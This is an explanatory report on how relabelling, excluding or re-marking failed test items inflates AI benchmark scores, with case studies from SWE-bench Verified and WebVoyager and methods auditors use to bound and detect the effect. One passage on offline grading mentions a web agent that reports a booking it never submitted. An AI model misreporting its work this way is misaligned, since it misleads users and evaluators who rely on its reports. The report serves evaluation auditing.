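# How relabelling failed or excluded test items can inflate AI benchmark scores, and how audits detect it

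## How a benchmark score is counted and who decides what counts

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems, with a method for marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to compare products. Developers also use some scores to judge how dangerous a model could be. The score is usually the percentage of counted tasks that the system passed. Both the number passed and the number counted can change after the test is over. Someone can drop a failed task because they consider it broken, or reread a failed answer and mark it correct. Either step raises the score without changing the system's answers. This report calls such steps relabelling. Relabelling is often justified, since benchmarks do contain broken tasks and marking does go wrong. But justified and unjustified changes affect the score in the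 same way, so readers can't tell them apart from the score alone.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and one attempt by one system at one item is a run. A grader, which may be a person, another AI model or, in programming, a set of automatic tests, gives each run a verdict of pass or fail. The evaluator then divides the number of passes by the number of items counted, called the denominator. A system with 400 passes and a denominator of 500 scores 80%.

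### One item, from issue to verdict

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test of 500 items. After its release in August 2024, its scores became a standard part of new model announcements. The items come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report a fault or request a feature in an "issue", and a programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed code change that often includes new tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned finished pairs of issues and pull requests into test items. The system under test receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the change, and must write its own change.

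One of the 500 items concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue text contains little more than an error message and a report that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The system searches the code for the cause and produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

The system cannot see the tests used to grade its patch. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and passed after the human programmer's repair. For the SymPy item, one of them checks that `kernS` now returns the right formula for the same input. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the human repair, and they detect patches that fix one thing but break another. The median item has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The grading program restores the old code, installs it, adds the tests, applies the system's patch and runs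 all the tests. The system gets credit for the item only if every test in both groups passes, and there is no partial credit.

### How the benchmark came to have 500 items

Exclusion, the removal of items from the count, was part of this benchmark from the start. Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects and ended with 2,294 items. They kept a pull request only if it resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, if the code installed and ran, and if at least one test went from fail to pass. They also tried to drop items whose tests call a new function by the name the human programmer gave it, because nobody could guess that name from the issue.

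These automatic filters let many bad items through. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user points out that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asks whether he is missing something. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a deprecation warning in the exact wording the programmers agreed on in a discussion that the system cannot read, so a sensible repair would fail. A correct answer graded as a failure is called a false fail, and a wrong or incomplete answer graded as a success is called a false pass.

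OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the clean-up that produced the 500 items. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's authors and hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 items drawn at random. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on whether the issue text was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings and removed any item that got a 2 or a 3 on either criterion, along with any item in which a reviewer flagged another major defect. The screening removed 68.3% of the items. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining items, keeping as many of the hardest as it could and drawing the rest at random.

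OpenAI conceded that the filter was probably too strict. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise could have come from an easier mix of items, so OpenAI grouped items by estimated difficulty and compared scores within the groups. Scores had risen there too, most clearly in the two easiest groups, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible items from every group.

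Both questions that reviewers had to rate were about false fails. Reviewers could note in a free-text field that an item's tests were too easy to pass with a wrong solution, but no rating scale covered false passes. A later OpenAI audit of the surviving items showed that the screening had also missed some false fails.

### Runs that end in neither a pass nor a fail

Many runs end before producing a working patch and a set of test results, so the evaluator needs a rule for counting such runs.

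| Status of the run | What happened | Rules an evaluator can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The answer met the grader's conditions | Count it among the passes and in the denominator |
| Fail | The grader worked and the answer fell short | Count it in the denominator only |
| Error | The software around the system broke down | Count a fail, run the item again, or leave it out |
| Timeout | The run reached a limit on time or steps | Count a fail, raise the limit, or leave it out |
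| Refusal | The system declined the task, or a safety filter blocked it | Count a fail, hand the task to another model, or leave it out |
| Unreadable output | The system answered in a form the grader cannot process | Count a fail, repair the format and grade it, or leave it out |
| Item declared invalid | Someone judged that nobody could answer or fairly grade the item | Keep the verdict, repair the item and run it again, or leave it out |

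The SWE-bench team chose strict rules for its own test. A malformed patch gets one automatic repair attempt, and if it still does not apply, the run scores zero. A test missing from the results counts as failed. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has separate lines for empty patches, for errors (including timeouts) and for failures that probably or possibly came from the testing environment rather than the patch. The environment failures also appear under the unresolved runs or the errors, so they "never remove anything from the total".

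In one experiment in the original paper, ChatGPT-3.5 received the files that the human programmer had edited, but these were often too long for it, and it produced patches for only 1,262 of the 2,294 items. Jimenez and colleagues still divided the 12 solved items by 2,294 and reported a score of 0.52%. Dividing by the number of patches would have given about 0.95%.

Other evaluators choose differently, and the same evaluator may vary its choices from test to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in 2026, gives examples in its footnotes. In an internal test of breaking into browser software, OpenAI stopped each run after 300 turns. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under that limit and 11.5% at similar settings with looser limits. OpenAI also handled refusals by a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in two ways. On a medical benchmark, it gave another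 Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, the questions that Anthropic's service refused. On three life-science and chemistry benchmarks, it left Fable 5.1 out of the comparison because the model refused most of the questions. OpenAI disclosed both choices, and both are defensible.

### Who sets the rule

A benchmark's creators can fix the denominator for scores on their own leaderboard. The SWE-bench team does this by reporting the percentage solved out of all 500 items in the Verified set, and it marks the entries that it ran or directly checked. Creators don't have this control over a score that a developer publishes on its own website.

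*SWE-bench Verified*, a description of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, shows that scores with the same name have used four different denominators. OpenAI counted 477 items for GPT-5. Anthropic counted 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and, after fixing the rest, all 500 for later models. Epoch AI itself counts 484, because 16 items do not run reliably on its computers. Some of their tests, for example, need a network connection, and others need software versions that conflict. Epoch AI expects leaving these items out to make a negligible difference.

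Outside evaluators may also have to decide whether to count answers that came from a different model. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) that several organisations could not fully test Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, because the model refused some prompts and the service routed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score that includes the rerouted answers measures the product customers use, but it is a weaker measure of Fable 5 itself.

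Often, though, the developer is also the evaluator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the long technical report that accompanies their release, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. For rival models, it generally took figures from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards. A table built this way can compare scores that companies counted under different rules. OpenAI faced this problem when comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it used Claude scores from the official settings instead of those Anthropic had obtained with modified tasks and grading. On BenchCAD, also in the comparison, it printed Claude scores that reflected three modifications and said so in a footnote.

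The written description of a rule can also be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for its earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card had described a change to BenchCAD's grading, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet use that change.

### Exclusion, re-marking and one-sided review

Relabelling takes two basic forms. Exclusion removes an item from the denominator because it is judged broken, impossible, unrunnable or out of scope. Re-marking changes a verdict after the first grading, for example, when a person reads a failed answer, finds it correct and changes the fail to a pass.

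An evaluator can exclude and re-mark items even-handedly by settling the exclusions before seeing any results, applying them to every system, and correcting false passes as well as false fails. One-sided review means checking only the failed runs for grading errors. Even if every correction is right, the score will still be biased upwards, because false fails become passes while false passes stay as they are. Someone who rereads only the failures would find the scikit-learn item with its unguessable warning, but not a bad patch that had passed weak tests.

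Training on test data is a separate problem. It changes a system's answers, because the system has already seen the questions or their solutions, but not how those answers are counted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students an exam beforehand. Publishing only the best of several models' scores is another separate problem, because leaving out the other scores distorts the results even if each score is counted correctly.

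### Why a developer would relabel

There are honest reasons to exclude some items. Some have tests that reject good answers, and others will not run on a given set of computers. Counting these items makes a system look weaker than it is, which can be a safety problem. OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench partly because it used the benchmark to help judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously. With impossible items included, a model could reach that level without its score showing it.

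A developer also gains from a high score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported its gains on tests "of interest to enterprise customers" and compared them with competitors' results. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work, the new model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, did so 59.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, from Google, 53.3%. Other leads are much smaller. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. On a benchmark of 500 items, a lead of 0.3 points would be less than two items. When scores are this close, even an honest developer may check its own model's failures more closely than its passes.

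Developers may benefit from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. They tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one may need restrictions that cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, which is replacing rare experts. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and strengthened the safeguards. When a test informs such decisions, leaving an impossible item in the denominator helps keep the score low. OpenAI's recent browser test, with 20 vulnerabilities, may include some impossible items. The company kept them in the count and noted that a score of 100% might therefore be out of reach.

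## How much relabelling can move a score

Suppose a benchmark has N items and a system passes P of them, for a score of P/N. If the evaluator drops k items that the system failed, the score becomes P/(N − k). If the evaluator instead re-marks m of the fails as passes, the score becomes (P + m)/N.

A model that passes 300 of 500 items scores 60%. Dropping 50 failed items raises the score to 66.7% (300 of 450). Counting those 50 as passes instead raises it to 70% (350 of 500). These gains are large for the field. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting the benchmark.

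### Why the same exclusions help a stronger system more

On a 500-item benchmark, changing one fail to a pass adds 0.2 percentage points, whatever the starting score. Dropping failed items adds more when the starting score is higher. If a system passes P of N items and k of its failures are dropped, its score rises from P/N to P/(N − k), a gain of (P/N) × k/(N − k). A system that starts with twice the score therefore gains twice as much from the same number of dropped failures.

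| Passes out of 500 | Plain score | After dropping 50 failures | After re-marking 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 22.2% | 30% |
| 200 | 40% | 44.4% | 50% |
| 300 | 60% | 66.7% | 70% |
| 400 | 80% | 88.9% | 90% |
| 450 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

If two systems score 80% and 60% on a 500-item test and both failed the same 50 items, dropping those items adds 8.9 points to the higher score and 6.7 to the lower one, so the lead grows from 20 points to 22.2. The order can't change, because both scores are multiplied by 500/450. But the developer of the leading system gains more points than its rival, even if the 50 items really were broken and everyone drops them.

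As the last row of the table shows, a system scores 100% once the evaluator has dropped all its failures. Even a very weak system can reach 100% this way. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one task whose scoring rule left unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of the task's 1,000 questions. Both were right, so it scored 100%, compared with 0.2% when all 1,000 questions were counted.

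On a small benchmark, excluding or relabelling a few items can noticeably change the score. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has fewer than 150 questions in its main score. Claude Fable 5 scored 82.2% with two unreadable replies excluded, and would have scored 81.0% if they had been counted as wrong.

### Exclusions that barely move a score, or lower it

Evaluators usually drop a mixture of passed and failed items. If a system scores s on all N items and d on the e items dropped, then dropping them changes its score by (s − d) × e/(N − e). If the system failed every dropped item, d is zero and the gain is the same as before. If it did as well on the dropped items as on the rest, the score stays the same, and if it did better on them, the score falls.

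Excluding items at random should leave the score about the same. Fifty items drawn at random from the 500 would contain, on average, 30 passes and 20 fails, leaving 270 passes out of 450, which is still 60%. Any one draw typically moves the score by about 0.7 points. Dropping 50 failures raises it by 6.7 points, about nine times as much, so chance is not a believable explanation for that gain.

Items dropped for technical reasons can be about as hard for a model as the rest, so dropping them barely changes its score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items, and it checked how much this matters. GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9% on a public leaderboard that uses all 500 items and would score 59.8% without those 16, which implies that it solved about ten of them, roughly its usual rate. In the worst case Epoch AI worked out, the exclusions would add 3.2 points, because a model that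 solved every item except those 16 would score 100% on the remaining 484 but 96.8% on all 500.

Excluding questions lowered scores in a benchmark on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for reading a person's fortune from a birth chart. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six systems on 3,000 questions, then used the results to cut the set to 2,492. Most of the 508 removed questions were too easy to tell the systems apart, and all six systems had answered 477 of them correctly. The top system, Kimi-K3, scored 75.56% on the shorter set. Adding the removed questions back gives it a score between 78.7% and 79.7%, so the exclusion lowered its score by about three to four points. Li and Huang rescored the stored answers without running the systems again, so the exclusion explains the whole difference.

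### The full-set range

A reader of a published score usually can't calculate d, because the developer hasn't reported how the system did on the dropped items or never managed to run them. But the reader can still work out a range for the score on all N items from the reported score, the size of the benchmark and the number of items left out. If e items are missing and the system passed P of the others, its score on all N items lies between P/N, if it would have failed every missing item, and (P + e)/N, if it would have passed them all. This full-set range is e/N wide, whatever the reported score.

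OpenAI gave all three when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, omitting 23 of the 500 items because they could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. A footnote lists the 23 by name. OpenAI also calculated the lower end of the range, 52.1%, by counting the missing items as zero.

A score of 54.6% on 477 items is about 260.4 passes. (No whole number of passes gives 54.6%, so the figure is probably an average over several runs.) Counting all 23 missing items as failures gives 260.4 out of 500, which is OpenAI's 52.1%, and counting them all as passes gives 283.4 out of 500, or about 56.7%. The published figure is near the middle of this range. Treating 54.6% as the score on the whole benchmark assumes that GPT-4.1 would have passed the missing items at the same rate as the others, which means 12 or 13 of the 23.

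That assumption may well be nearly right. Items that fail to run on one organisation's computers may still be solvable elsewhere. Of the 16 items that Epoch AI leaves out, 11 had been solved at least once in runs for the public leaderboard. A count alone would have given the same range, but because OpenAI named its 23 items, anyone with a working set-up could run them and replace the range with a single number.

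OpenAI left out the same 23 items four months later, when it reported 74.9% for its next flagship, GPT-5, in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The possible range on all 500 items is 71.5% to 76.1%. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) listed GPT-5's score on all 500 items as 72.8%, which is inside the range but 2.1 points below the original figure. Some of that drop could come from the 23 restored items, and some from a different prompt or different editing tools, since the two pages do not describe identical set-ups.

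The range accounts only for exclusions. If an evaluator has also changed m fails to passes, a cautious reader would subtract m/N from the lower end. A system may also score differently if it runs the same items twice, and the range doesn't include that variation, so it isn't a margin of error.

### When a lead can reverse

Suppose two systems, A and B, are scored on the same 477 items from a 500-item test. A passes 270 (56.6%) and B passes 256 (53.7%), so A leads by 2.9 percentage points. If A passes 4 of the 23 missing items and B passes 20, their totals on the full test are 274 (54.8%) and 276 (55.2%), and B leads by 0.4 points.

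This is possible, but only if B passes at least 15 more of the missing items than A does, because A is 14 passes ahead. If the lead is bigger than the number of missing items, no result on them can reverse it. With 23 of 500 items missing, that applies to any lead above 23/477, or 4.8 points. In August 2025 OpenAI reported GPT-5 at 74.9% and its older model o3 at 69.1%, with the same 23 items missing from both scores. GPT-5 led by 5.8 points, so it would still be ahead even if o3 had passed all 23 missing items and GPT-5 none.

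Medical researchers use the same kind of test when patients drop out of a trial. *Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods* recommends assuming that everyone lost from the treated group did well and everyone lost from the comparison group did badly, then assuming the opposite. If the treatment does better under both assumptions, the missing patients can't account for its advantage.

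A lead that survives this test can still be due to chance. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) measures how well AI models predict particular people's answers to questions, and compares the results when the models get different information about those people. The paper allowed for the smallest and the largest possible error on each missing answer, and the direction of the difference held throughout in 256 of 270 comparisons. It held in only 102 once the paper also allowed for chance in which people were sampled.

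A lead is easier to overturn when only one of the two developers leaves items out. On August 5, 2025, two days before the GPT-5 launch, Anthropic published a SWE-bench Verified score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, based on all 500 items. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) notes that OpenAI's scores use only 477. GPT-5's 74.9% looked like a lead of 0.4 points. Depending on how it would have done on the 23 excluded items, GPT-5 could be anywhere from 3.0 points behind to 1.6 points ahead on the full set. OpenAI later gave a score of 72.8% for GPT-5 on all 500 items, which would put it 1.7 points behind. The two companies also ran their models with different tools, so the scores would not be fully comparable even if both covered the same items.

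Excluding the same items for every system can also reverse a lead. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor to find faults in benchmark tasks. They then recalculated the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the tasks it flagged. Removing only tasks with major faults, which make a task unsolvable, raised the leading entries' scores by four or five points. Removing tasks with either major or minor faults raised them by 11 to 13 points.

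Two of those entries changed places once the faulty tasks were removed. A coding agent from the company EPAM, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, had a public score of 76.8%, and one from Sonar, running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had 74.8%. With the tasks that had major faults removed, EPAM's agent still led by 81.3% to 80.0%. With those that had minor faults removed too, Sonar's led by 88.0% to 87.5%. Sonar's agent gained more because it had failed more of the removed tasks. The larger gains for stronger systems in the earlier table are guaranteed only when both systems failed the same removed tasks.

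Flags for minor faults appear less reliable than flags for major ones. When Wang and colleagues had people check samples of both, the reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major faults flagged on this benchmark and 63% of 30 minor faults, which were drawn from 12 benchmarks and flagged without looking at recorded runs. The order reverses only when minor faults are counted, which is a reason to trust the original order somewhat more than the new one.

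The denominator can also differ from system to system within one test. In the Bazi benchmark, the top three systems on the shorter set were Kimi-K3 at 75.56%, GLM-5.3 at 75.08% and Qwen3.8-Max at 74.84%. Li and Huang counted unreadable or empty answers as wrong. These made up about 5% of Kimi-K3's answers and 6% of Qwen3.8-Max's, but only 0.2% of GLM-5.3's. Dividing each system's correct answers by its readable answers instead puts Qwen3.8-Max first at 79.6%, just ahead of Kimi-K3 at 79.5%. GLM-5.3 falls from half a point behind the leader to more than four points behind.

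## Removing items as impossible, outdated or unrunnable

WebVoyager tests web agents, which are AI systems that operate a browser to carry out a user's request. Its 643 tasks use 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and GitHub. One task asks for a vegetarian lasagna recipe that uses zucchini and is rated at least four stars. A person or another AI model judges the result, usually from the agent's answer and some screenshots.

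Tasks that use live websites go out of date. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues found in *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) that more than 75 of WebVoyager's tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali in January 2024, which can no longer be booked. Other tasks depend on web content that has disappeared. In June 2025 the developers of Aime, a web agent for office work, found that BBC News no longer had the "Market Data" section needed for one task. WebVoyager's creators have not kept the tasks up to date, so each developer decides which to repair and which to remove.

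### Who removed what

Emergence AI tested Agent-E, an early entrant, on all 643 tasks. The developers moved expired dates forward by eight months, according to *Agent-E* (2024). Most later developers removed some tasks. Zunic reports in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that Browser Use, an open-source agent, scored 89.1% after 55 tasks were removed. He explains that some tasks were impossible, for instance because Apple did not show prices for certain products. Skyvern, which makes a competing agent, removed eight tasks because their answers were no longer valid.

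OpenAI removed 35 "broken" tasks before scoring its agent, Operator. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), reports a score of 87% without mentioning the removals. A linked OpenAI document, *CUA eval extra information* (2025), discloses them and warns that scores based on different sets of removed tasks may not be comparable. Akkil and colleagues list the number of tasks removed for Operator as unknown, so even auditors can miss a figure published in a linked document.

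The table below adds later entrants and gives each one's full-set range, the lowest and highest scores possible on all 643 tasks. The figures for Kura, browser-control and Wuying, and the score for Surfer 2, come from a leaderboard run by Steel.dev, which supplies browsers for AI agents. The figures for Convergence and Google's prototype Project Mariner come from Akkil and colleagues. The rest come from the developers' own reports, including *Surfer 2* (2025), *Fara-7B* (2025) and, for TinyFish, Le's *#1 on WebVoyager*.

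| System | Date | Tasks removed | Tasks counted | Reported score | Range on all 643 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | July 2024 | 0 | 643 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Kura | November 2024 | 41 | 602 | 87.0% | 81.5–87.9% |
| Browser Use | December 2024 | 55 | 586 | 89.1% | 81.2–90.0% |
| Project Mariner | December 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 83.5% | Unknown |
| Skyvern 2.0 | January 2025 | 8 | 635 | 85.85% | 84.8–86.0% |
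| Convergence | January 2025 | 3 | 640 | 82% | 81.6–82.1% |
| Operator | January 2025 | 35 | 608 | 87% | 82.3–87.7% |
| Aime | June 2025 | 16 | 627 | 92.3% | 90.0–92.5% |
| Surfer 2 | October 2025 | 53 | 590 | 97.1% | 89.1–97.4% |
| Fara-7B | November 2025 | About 48 | 595 | 73.5% | 68.0–75.5% |
| TinyFish | May 2026 | 2 | 641 | 91.1% | 90.8–91.1% |
| browser-control, with Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 28 | 615 | 99.2% | 94.9–99.2% |
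| Wuying | August 2026 | 0 | 643 | 80.6% | 80.6% |

Between November 2024 and January 2025, five developers removed 41, 55, 8, 3 and 35 tasks. They probably had different standards for what made a task impossible, or some had more trouble than others reaching certain sites. The websites can hardly have changed enough in three months to explain the differences.

Browser Use removed 55 of the 643 tasks, which should leave 588, but Zunic reports 586 and does not explain the difference. A score of 89.1% on 586 tasks is about 522 passes, or 81.2% of the full 643. On 588 tasks it would be about 524 passes, or 81.5%. Browser Use's staff also changed some fails to passes by hand, so its full-set score under the original verdicts could be lower.

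Browser Use's lead over Skyvern, 89.1% to 85.85%, depends on these removals. Skyvern removed only eight tasks, so it kept at least 47 of the 55 that Browser Use dropped. If all 55 were impossible, Skyvern must have failed the ones it kept, and its 545 or so passes came from the other 588 tasks at most. That would give it at least 92.7% on those tasks, well above Browser Use. If some of the 55 were possible, Browser Use skipped tasks that its rival had to attempt. Either way, the published scores don't show which agent was better. (The 92.7% also assumes that Skyvern did not make any of the impossible tasks solvable by editing them, and it did edit some tasks.)

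OpenAI compared Operator's 87% with earlier records of 56.0% for agents that can control a whole computer and 87.0% for agents that only browse the web. Both match figures published by Kura. According to Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* leaderboard, the 87.0% is Kura's own score on 602 tasks, and the 56.0% is the score of an Anthropic agent on a sample of 50 of them. Operator's score appears to be based on 608 tasks. Although Operator and Kura are tied, their scores on the full set could differ by several points in either direction.

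Removing tasks casts less doubt on a score when the agent passes nearly all the remaining ones. The browser-control agent, running on Claude Fable 5, passed 610 of the 615 remaining tasks. Steel.dev says that four of the 28 removed tasks had become impossible, but doesn't explain the other 24. If the agent had failed all 28, it would still have passed 94.9% of the full set, more than any 2025 entrant in the table except possibly Surfer 2.

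### Impossible, or only difficult?

In the audit by Akkil and colleagues, two annotators independently read all 643 tasks. Akkil and colleagues conclude that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed were difficult rather than impossible. They give no count, and most of them work for Emergence AI, whose Agent-E competes with Browser Use. But other developers' results also suggest that people label tasks "impossible" too freely.

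Skyvern, for example, dropped a task that asks when and where Apple will release its Vision Pro headset, because the headset was already out. Five months later, Aime's developers kept the task and recorded a pass. The wording is out of date, but the question still has an answer. Zunic mentions a lack of chocolate chip cookie recipes as one reason for Browser Use's removals. Akkil and colleagues discuss what may be the same task, a search for a five-star cookie recipe, and consider it hard because the agent often has to look through several pages of results.

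Whether a task can run may depend on the agent's connection and browser. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) removed all 43 tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary website because a bot check stopped its agent on nearly every visit. *RMSWeb* (2026), by another team, ran the same 43 tasks after changing how its browser identified itself to the site. Another agent, Browser Use, had a reported success rate of 91% on the site's tasks.

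Others may reuse a published list of removed tasks long afterwards. The *RMSWeb* team adopted Browser Use's list in August 2026, some 20 months after the original test, and said the 55 tasks were outdated and could not be fixed by changing their dates. If Akkil and colleagues are right, many of them were only difficult. The team did apply the list to all its own models and printed the number of tasks beside most of the scores it compared. Readers can therefore see that its smaller model scored 86.4% on 588 tasks, while a GPT-5 agent in another paper scored 90.6% on 595.

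### How much the removals raised one score

One of Pham-Dinh and colleagues' agents passed 60.3% of all 643 tasks and 69.2% of the 536 left after removals, a gain of 8.9 points. It had passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks, or about 16%. The 69.2% alone would be consistent with a full-set score anywhere from 57.7%, if the agent had failed every removed task, to 74.3%, if it had passed them all. The actual score was near the bottom of that range, as one would expect if most of the removed tasks were impossible for the agent.

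Of the 107 tasks, the researchers dropped 48 because the Fara-7B team had treated them as impossible, 43 because of the dictionary's bot check, and 16 because they had run them with old wording that the Fara-7B team had since updated. The 17 passes mean that some of these tasks were possible or that the AI judge accepted wrong answers. In two full runs, 93% of the attempts at the dictionary tasks ended with the agent reporting the bot check. Only about six did not, so at least 11 of the passes probably came from the other 64 tasks.

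The researchers chose the blocked site for removal after seeing results from full runs by this agent and an earlier version of it. But they removed the whole site rather than individual failures, which made it harder to favour the agent.

The same researchers also removed sites from a second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, if at least half of the attempts on them ended at a bot check or a similar barrier. This removed 20 of 300 tasks and raised the agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. The increase was small because removing whole sites also removed tasks the agent had passed. It had passed about four of the 20, close to its usual rate.

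### Rewriting a task instead of removing it

Most developers also edited some of the tasks they kept, usually to replace expired dates. Browser Use changed the year, and Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved dates forward by three years. Akkil and colleagues point out that changing a date can affect a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a booking calendar month by month. To avoid this, their version of the benchmark uses a program that sets each date a fixed number of days after the test.

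Skyvern also changed the requirements of some tasks. One task required a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe, and Skyvern rewrote it to accept 4.5 stars or more. Akkil and colleagues say that Skyvern made numerous tasks easier. In its launch post, Skyvern describes the edits as minor and mentions only the eight removals and the new dates. But the post also links to a full list of the changes, and Skyvern published every run, so outsiders could check what it had done.

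A rewritten task stays in the denominator, so a reader who checks only the number of tasks won't notice the change. The full-set range doesn't account for the change either. If easier wording had turned ten of Skyvern's fails into passes, its score would have risen by 1.6 points, which is more than the 1.2-point width of the full-set range produced by its eight removals.

Correcting an outdated reference answer is a different kind of edit, because it leaves the agent's task unchanged. In the test Le describes, the evaluation lab Mersault updated outdated reference answers for 101 tasks and removed only two tasks. Without such corrections, an agent that read the current website correctly could fail. But 101 tasks are almost a sixth of the benchmark, so the scores depend heavily on the quality of the new answers. TinyFish paid for the test and came first, but all four agents faced the same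 updated benchmark, and the AI model that marked their answers was not made by the developer whose models most of them used.

### Why Operator's score fell from 87% to 68.6%

After their audit, Akkil and colleagues built a revised benchmark of 535 tasks, with 45 for search engines and 35 for each of the other 14 websites. Operator scored 68.6% on it, 18.4 points below OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's removals can account for at most 4.7 points of this gap. Operator's 87% on 608 tasks is about 529 passes. If it would have failed all 35 removed tasks, its score on the full 643 would be 82.3%. At least 13.7 points of the gap must come from something else.

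Akkil and colleagues changed the tasks, the rules and the grading together, so there are several possible causes. They estimated that about 15% of the original tasks were too easy because an AI model could answer them from memory or with a simple search. They removed such tasks, including one about the men's 100-metre world record, and added harder ones. In one new task, the agent must find an Adobe earnings press release and report the company's forecast for the next quarter.

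The new rules also require the agent to finish each task on a named website. In the original test, an agent that got stuck could try another site or a search engine. In the new test, two researchers judged each result against written criteria, whereas OpenAI had used GPT-4o as an automatic judge. Akkil and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic judges disagreed with people on 20% to 40% of WebVoyager results. The websites had also changed since OpenAI's test. Readers can't tell from one overall score how much each difference contributed.

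Another test also suggests that removals were not the main cause. For *Fara-7B*, Microsoft researchers tested computer-use-preview, a related model that OpenAI offered to programmers. They removed about 48 tasks, more than OpenAI had, yet the model scored only 70.9%. The comparison is indirect because this model was not identical to Operator's and the researchers allowed it 100 steps per task, half OpenAI's default limit.

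### Benchmarks whose items stay fixed

SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, uses stored copies of code, so its items don't change when a website does. Evaluators can often repair items that won't run on their computers, as Anthropic did when it went from 489 items to all 500. The benchmark's developers have also repaired many such faults for their official leaderboard.

Epoch AI excluded 16 items, which could add at most 3.2 points to a score. It repaired another item by amending its list of tests instead of dropping it. By the same calculation, the 55 WebVoyager tasks that Browser Use removed could add up to 8.6 points, and the 107 that Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed could add up to 16.6.

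Researchers can similarly make a web benchmark more stable by testing agents on stored or simulated websites. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) uses an offline version of WebVoyager that keeps all 643 tasks. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on it than their developers had reported for the live version. Fara-7B had the largest drop, from 73.5% to 40.4%. Its developers had removed about 48 tasks from the live test, but restoring them would lower the live score by at most about 5.5 points.

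Stricter grading probably explains some of the remaining difference. The offline version checks the website's database, so an agent that reports a booking it never submitted will fail. But offline sites may leave out pages or features that an agent would encounter on the live web.

### Conditions for a fair exclusion

Someone who has already seen the results can easily pick out items whose removal would raise a score, and may do so unintentionally because people tend to investigate failures. The evaluator should therefore set the removal rule before seeing the results. A rule such as "remove any task whose web page no longer exists" can be applied without any test runs. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found their 16 tasks with outdated wording by comparing texts. Setting the rule in advance prevents the evaluator from removing tasks because a favoured agent failed them, but the score can still rise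 considerably if the rule removes tasks that nobody could complete.

Some faults, such as a site that blocks automated visitors, appear only when an agent runs. *FocusMem* (2026) removed WebVoyager tasks with outside obstructions once, leaving 598, and used that set for every method and run. Every system in a comparison should face the same tasks with the same wording. In the Mersault test, TinyFish led Browser Use by 2.8 points on 641 shared tasks, and the two removed tasks could not have reversed that lead. By contrast, Steel.dev notes that browser-control's run with Claude Opus 4.8 used 47 prompt edits made for that model, which makes its 90.4% harder to compare with the 99.2% for Fable 5.

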